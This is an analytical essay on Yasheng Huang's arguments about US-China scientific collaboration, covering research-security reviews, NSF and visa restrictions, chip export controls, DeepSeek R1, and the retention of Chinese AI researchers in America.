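The reviewers could reasonably approve a version of the project in which the researchers track vehicles on footage they record themselves, pay for the work with university money and agree in writing to publish everything. The reviewers would weigh the risk that the method ends up in a surveillance system or a military drone against the loss of contact with a strong Chinese laboratory. Once the paper was published, however, the camera maker and the Chinese army could read it too.

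### Tiffert's objection

Tiffert raised this problem at the Hoover Institution. He wants to preserve the freedom that NSDD-189 protects, but he said some open research is only one or two steps from uses that would harm American interests or values. He said some actors exploit the openness as "a pantry they can raid". He therefore thinks scientists should not treat all research that export controls don't cover as permitted. He warned that the government would intervene heavily if universities did not deal with the risk themselves. He would let most projects go ahead, with safeguards if necessary.

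The MIT group cited a study by Jeffrey Stoff and Tiffert that supports his concern. Stoff and Tiffert examined a Chinese AI institute and concluded that nobody can rule out the diversion of research to harmful uses. Even if an institute follows ethical standards and has no military ties, the central government and the Communist Party ultimately control it.

Huang replied that Tiffert and Michelson disagreed less than it seemed. He said both accept open research as the first principle, so they only need to decide in great detail which areas need limits. He was right that they share the principle, but that does not settle how many exceptions there should be. If much of AI research is one or two steps from harm, careful review could produce a long list of restrictions. Huang's approach leads to narrow limits only if dangerous projects are fairly rare and experts can recognise them in advance.

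A stronger reply would use the distinction between published results and unpublished know-how, which came up in the discussion of Gao Huajian's career. Refusing to work with a partner can protect the know-how, but not the results.

### Reciprocity

Huang also thinks the United States should have asked for more in return. He said in the ChinaTalk interview that it could have insisted on more balanced exchanges of scholars and students. The host, Jordan Schneider, described an analogy from Huang's book in which MIT would hold exchanges with Saudi universities only if Saudi women were equally eligible.

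Schneider noted that the book also credits Donald Trump with being the first president to introduce reciprocity and conditional engagement. Huang agreed and said Trump had changed the rules of the game. Americans now had to accept the new framework, he said, but they could "play the game better than he did".

A demand for reciprocity works only if the United States is prepared to withdraw when China refuses. Huang said in the same interview that China can engage and disengage as it likes, while America "cannot really disengage once engaged". Withdrawal would also cause the scientific losses he warns about. The demand is easier to enforce in a single project or publication. Tiffert described a paper in the biology journal *Cell* whose authors withheld their data because of China's data security laws. The journal published it anyway, though it could have insisted on its usual standards without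 cutting off other Chinese scientists.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The two governments adopted some of this thinking in December 2024, when they renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement. Huang had published a comment on the agreement in *Nature* that July. According to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, the new text requires reciprocity, commits both sides to share data from joint work and provides a binding way to settle disputes. The agreement formally covers only cooperation between the governments, so it does not protect university projects.

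The Quincy Institute proposes extending the approach to universities by sorting research into green, amber and red lists. Research on AI ethics might be green, general optimisation algorithms amber and weapons targeting red. Scientists would find this easier to predict than a separate ruling on each project, and experts would still review the amber cases. But amber research would need review before publication, and NSDD-189 discourages this kind of middle category.

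The number of papers with both American and Chinese authors has already fallen, from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, the Quincy Institute reports. Over a decade, joint work on advanced neural networks fell by 54%, while joint work on geophysics and gravity measurements rose by 43%. This looks partly like the field-by-field caution that Huang recommends. However, joint work on water treatment and on urban transport each fell by about 46%, which security concerns explain less easily.

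Several recent American measures are much broader than Huang's rule. He told the Hoover audience that Florida had passed a law restricting Chinese students' work in laboratories at its state universities. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's merging of military and civilian technology. The MIT group complained that the government had never made clear which institutions the proclamation covered.

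On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced plans to aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas and examine new applications more closely. The Asian American Scholar Forum objected that the policy targeted students by national origin and field of study. Two weeks later, Trump wrote that Chinese students would keep access to American universities under a pending trade deal, according to APS News' *Chinese students to retain visas* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Petition to Secretary Rubio* (2026) argues that singling out students with "CCP connections" is impractical because virtually every Chinese citizen has some, through a school principal, an employer or local officials.

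The NSF has moved furthest from case-by-case review. In a letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, it announced that it would forbid scientists to work with organisations on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees, on projects it funds. Lead researchers also could not hold posts at these organisations or accept research support from them. The agency had concluded that measures to reduce the risk were "not sufficient". Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. The NSF planned to start the ban in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

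SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) overstated the ban's reach at the time by describing it as covering "nearly all Chinese research institutions". The Chinese medical site DXY (丁香园) checked the public lists in mid-July for *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026) and did not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang universities listed under their own names. But the lists can grow quickly. The state-run China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong later that month to its list, which now names 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese.

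MIT's approach also excludes some institutions, so the disagreement is partly about how long the list should be. The MIT group based its exclusions on military work, intelligence work and human rights abuses, and wanted reviewers to judge the other partners. The NSF plan rules out working with a listed university even on a joint earthquake project. It is easier to follow and cheaper to run, but it does not allow the scientific judgement that Huang wants.

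The White House budget office has proposed a still broader rule, which would set new terms for all federal grants. It would extend NASA's 2011 ban on funding bilateral projects with China to every federal agency, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' account of a *Washington Post* report. Congress has stopped the budget office from completing the rule, but that block expires on 11 December 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by the biologists' association AIBS.

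## What does Huang's reasoning imply for chip export controls and the AI competition?

Huang does not appear to have publicly judged the American rules against selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. He came closest to a direct statement on export controls in *China* (2020), his slides for an MIT conference on 28 April that year, where he argued that decoupling would do substantial, long-term damage to both countries. His 2024 commentary in *Nature*, *Why US-China relations are too important to be left to politicians*, is about collaboration between researchers. His position on the chip rules therefore has to be inferred from his reasoning, some of which favours the rules.

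### The business argument of 2020

Huang's main economic point was that American technology companies pay for research out of their income, much of which comes from China. He cited a 2018 estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that they earned $100 billion to $150 billion a year there. Sixteen companies, including Apple and Intel, had made $105.5 billion in China, 23% of their combined revenue. Federal research spending had not grown for many years, so he saw little to replace the money if the companies lost their Chinese customers. He also showed estimates of what American firms would lose if new export controls cut their exports by 5, 10 or 20%, though nobody yet knew which scenario was realistic.

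Huang did not oppose all restrictions. He wanted their goals to be "specific and targeted", and said that Trump's trade war failed this test because it mixed the trade deficit with intellectual property, market entry, investment and human rights. He recommended tit-for-tat, in which the United States would open its market to Chinese companies only as far as China opened its own to American companies, and keep each response in proportion. Alibaba, for example, could run its content delivery network freely around the world, while American cloud companies in China had to form joint ventures and accept minority stakes. Huang wanted the US government to have licensing power over individual businesses so that it could respond to such cases.

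Tit-for-tat does not suit AI chip controls well. It works because the other side can regain access by behaving better, but the chip rules are meant to keep a military rival behind no matter how it treats American companies. The demand for narrow, clearly stated goals still applies.

### If China needed the West, why not cut it off?

Huang's account of China's growth gives supporters of export controls an argument. In the ChinaTalk interview, co-host Ilari Mäkelä said Huang's book attributes much of this growth to a "hidden pluralism" that came from globalisation, academic cooperation and the influence of Hong Kong and Taiwan. Huang did not dispute this. He complained that Xi and many Western observers both mistakenly credit infrastructure and state power. He said productivity collapsed when China's leaders fully embraced that view, though GDP kept growing fast for a while.

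China has a similar dependence in scientific research. The World Economic Forum's *US-China tensions* (2025) reports that American-based scientists took part in over 45% of China's high-impact research with foreign partners. The figure excludes work that Chinese scientists did without foreigners, so the American share of all China's high-impact research would be lower. Huang has argued that working with Western universities gave Chinese scientists some of the academic freedom they lacked at home. In 2023 he predicted that China would still innovate with less collaboration, but at much higher cost and in fewer fields.

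A supporter of export controls would welcome that result. Huang replies that the United States loses talent and ideas too, but this is only a partial answer. Suppose a restriction slows Chinese progress by 10% and American progress by 3%. Both countries are worse off, yet the American lead grows. Someone who fears a Chinese military advantage will accept that loss. Huang counts both countries' losses because he thinks everyone shares in scientific progress. In 2020 he wrote that Chinese people were wrong to cheer Trump for undermining the United States, since they also benefit from American drugs and algorithms. To persuade a supporter of controls, he has to show either that America loses about as much as China or that the shared loss matters more than the lead.

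He can show this more easily for people and open research than for chips. An American laboratory that hires a Chinese scientist gets the scientist's work. If the government turns the scientist away, a laboratory in China or Europe gets it instead. Published research can benefit both countries, because an American who reads a Chinese paper takes nothing from its other readers. When the United States sells a chip, it gets money and the buyer gets the computing power. Only one data centre can use the chip at a time, so when supply is short, a sale to China leaves fewer chips for other buyers. The money pays for research, as Huang said in 2020, but a company may be able to earn it from another customer.

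Chip policy can still affect people directly. The October 2022 rule limits how "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents, may support advanced chipmaking in China. This put Chinese American engineers at Chinese chip companies in a difficult position. Prosecuting scientists can also damage American chip research. Fortune (2022) reported that five months after prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, he helped discover what MIT said might be the best semiconductor material ever found. A government that wants to lead in chips has good reason to keep such people, whatever it decides about exports.

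### The chip rules since 2022

The United States has been tightening its controls on chip technology since 2018 to keep its lead and slow China down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The October 2022 rule went much further than earlier measures. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains that the rule restricted China's access to the most advanced American chips, the software for designing them and the machines for making them. It also covered foreign manufacturers that rely on American technology, which gave it a wide reach because every high-end chip has some connection to the United States.

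In October 2023 the Biden administration closed a gap that had let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell modified versions of its chips to China. On 2 December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle, and updated its list of forbidden chipmaking tools, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Biden administration's last set of restrictions, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have imposed complex licensing requirements on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded that rule, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025).

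Trump's policy has shifted several times. His administration banned the sale of certain Nvidia chips to China in April 2025, and in July Nvidia said the government would allow the sales again. The World Economic Forum (2025) reported that major American companies had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales, apparently in return for licenses. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department switched to reviewing license applications for such chips case by case.

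Case-by-case licensing resembles what Huang recommended in 2020, but the payments fail his test of clear goals. A 15% or 25% fee does not reduce the danger if a chip would give the Chinese army a dangerous advantage, and national security is a poor reason to charge the fee if it would not. The AI Diffusion Rule would have been too broad by his standard, since it covered most of the world to stop chips reaching a few countries. Triolo makes a broader version of this complaint in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, arguing that the Biden administration promised tight limits on a few critical technologies but gradually extended them to large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries.

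The reversal of summer 2025 also fits Huang's remark that China can disengage when it likes while America cannot. Washington gave up its ban within three months, and Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chips. The remark fits the longer record less well, since the United States kept Nvidia's best chips off the legal Chinese market for more than three years despite the company's objections. Huang was thinking mainly of the 1990s and 2000s, when American manufacturers and banks wanted access to China and few politicians opposed them.

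### Are the controls slowing China?

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under Biden, gave Congress some of the clearest figures in favour of the controls on 20 November 2025 (McGuire, 2025). He was defending a policy from his own time in government. He testified that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best, and that American companies and their suppliers made far more of them. The two advantages multiply, so if the United States had ten times as many chips, for example, and each was five times better, it would have fifty times the computing power. McGuire also pointed out that China imported $385 billion of semiconductors in 2024, more than any other good, including oil.

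China was already behind in advanced chips before 2022, so the controls cannot have caused the whole gap. Still, Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's best chips and would probably have bought many more of them without the controls.

Chinese AI models have come closer to American ones than one would expect from their hardware. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on math and coding tests. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the October 2022 rule.

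R1 does not prove that the controls have failed, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with better chips. Nvidia could also sell the H800 to China legally until October 2023, so R1 is weak evidence about the tighter rules that followed. Training one excellent model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of users or running thousands of experiments at once. The controls may therefore limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model. But if the aim was to keep Chinese models well behind American ones, R1 was a bad sign. Shared knowledge probably helped DeepSeek catch up, and a ban on hardware does not stop Chinese engineers from reading published methods or studying the behaviour of American models.

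The controls also have drawbacks. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that they have seriously limited China's access to the equipment it needs for next-generation chips, but that China has responded by investing more in its own industry. American firms are losing market share in China, along with revenue they need for new technology. This is Huang's 2020 argument applied to the chip rules. It is stronger for American chip-equipment makers, which sell heavily to Chinese factories, than for Nvidia, which has often had more orders for its AI chips than it could fill.

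Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, goes further and thanks the United States for pressure that he says pushed Huawei to develop a new chip architecture (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*). Xu has an interest in telling Washington that its policy has backfired, and China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Even so, a Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, and those orders help Huawei improve.

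### Batteries and chips

Huang's example of A123, a battery company, suggests which controls should matter most. At the Hoover Institution in 2024, a businessman who had lost technology to former employees asked why the United States should bother with exchange if China would take some of its inventions. Huang replied that Chinese companies are better at scaling up technologies than at inventing them, and that America often fails to scale what it invents. An MIT professor had pioneered A123's technology. Huang said American firms could not develop and deploy it, so a Chinese company bought A123 at a fair price and did. He concluded that Americans could not blame China for their own failure.

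A123 is good evidence that an American invention can fail for lack of customers and investors willing to wait for returns, but it explains only a small part of China's success with electric cars. The company received large federal grants and still went bankrupt in 2012, after which the Chinese car-parts maker Wanxiang bought most of it at auction. CATL and BYD, which now dominate Chinese battery production, developed separately.

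If Huang is right about scaling, the controls on chipmaking tools matter more than the controls on finished chips. A ban on chips denies China a certain amount of computing power, while a ban on tools stops Chinese manufacturers from doing what he thinks they do best, which is mass-producing a technology that works. Battery makers faced no comparable barrier. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire likewise argues that AI chips differ from other industries in which China has replaced foreign suppliers. If Chinese companies learn to make good enough tools, though, Huang's view implies that they will catch up quickly.

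### Restricting collaboration and cutting research

Huang's objection to decoupling depends partly on US domestic policy. He told the Hoover audience that cutting off collaboration would be "okay" if the government spent more on science and education. Instead it was restricting collaboration while reducing the National Science Foundation's budget, and so losing both foreign help and domestic research. He contrasted this with the US response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, when the government treated a foreign threat as a reason to invest in science. He said federal research spending was then several times larger as a share of the economy, which is roughly true of the mid-1960s peak.

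To show that science needs more people than it used to, he cited a paper that found it takes 17 times as many researchers to sustain Moore's law as it did in the 1970s. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He was probably thinking of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb put the figure at more than 18. Their calculation rests on a simple relation:

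growth in chip density = research productivity × number of researchers

Chip density kept growing by about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so productivity per researcher must have fallen to about one-eighteenth of its old level. With only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, density would now grow by about 2% a year. The economists estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure also includes money spent on equipment.

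Huang's figure is close enough, and it supports his call for more scientists and more money. It also helps the case for chip controls. If each advance takes more research than the last, rebuilding the whole industry alone will be very expensive for a country. The United States gains only if it keeps advancing in the meantime. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* similarly accepts that it makes sense to deny China the most advanced chip technology, but warns that restrictions alone are not enough. Huang praised the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, but complained that Congress had not provided the money it promised for science.

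### Do Chinese AI researchers stay?

In AI, Huang's warnings should apply most directly to talent. In 2020 he pointed out that American science and engineering laboratories relied heavily on people from abroad, especially China, and that the two countries collaborated particularly extensively on AI research. He also thought China had an edge in using AI, because its big technology companies could combine data from shopping, payments and social media. His slides on AI covered data, public attitudes, investment and patents, but not computing power, which the chip rules target.

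In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI scientists who had been working at American universities or companies in 2019. It found that 87 were still at American institutions, a loss of a little over 2% a year during a period that included most of the China Initiative, the pandemic and the first chip controls. AI researchers had unusually good reasons to stay, since American companies offered them very high pay and access to the most computing power, so the result does not show that biologists or physicists were equally willing to remain.

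The study counts against any claim that fear drove large numbers of the best Chinese AI researchers out of America. But it began with people who already had jobs in the United States, and Huang worries most about new PhDs and students who never come. It also ended before 2026. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) cannot show whether the rate of departure has risen since then, because it lists only people who left.

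High retention strengthens Huang's case for letting Chinese students in. If most of the best researchers left after a few years, supporters of tighter visa rules could argue that America was training its competitor's workforce. Since most stay, a ban on Chinese AI students would mainly deprive American laboratories of future staff and leave more of those students to work in China.
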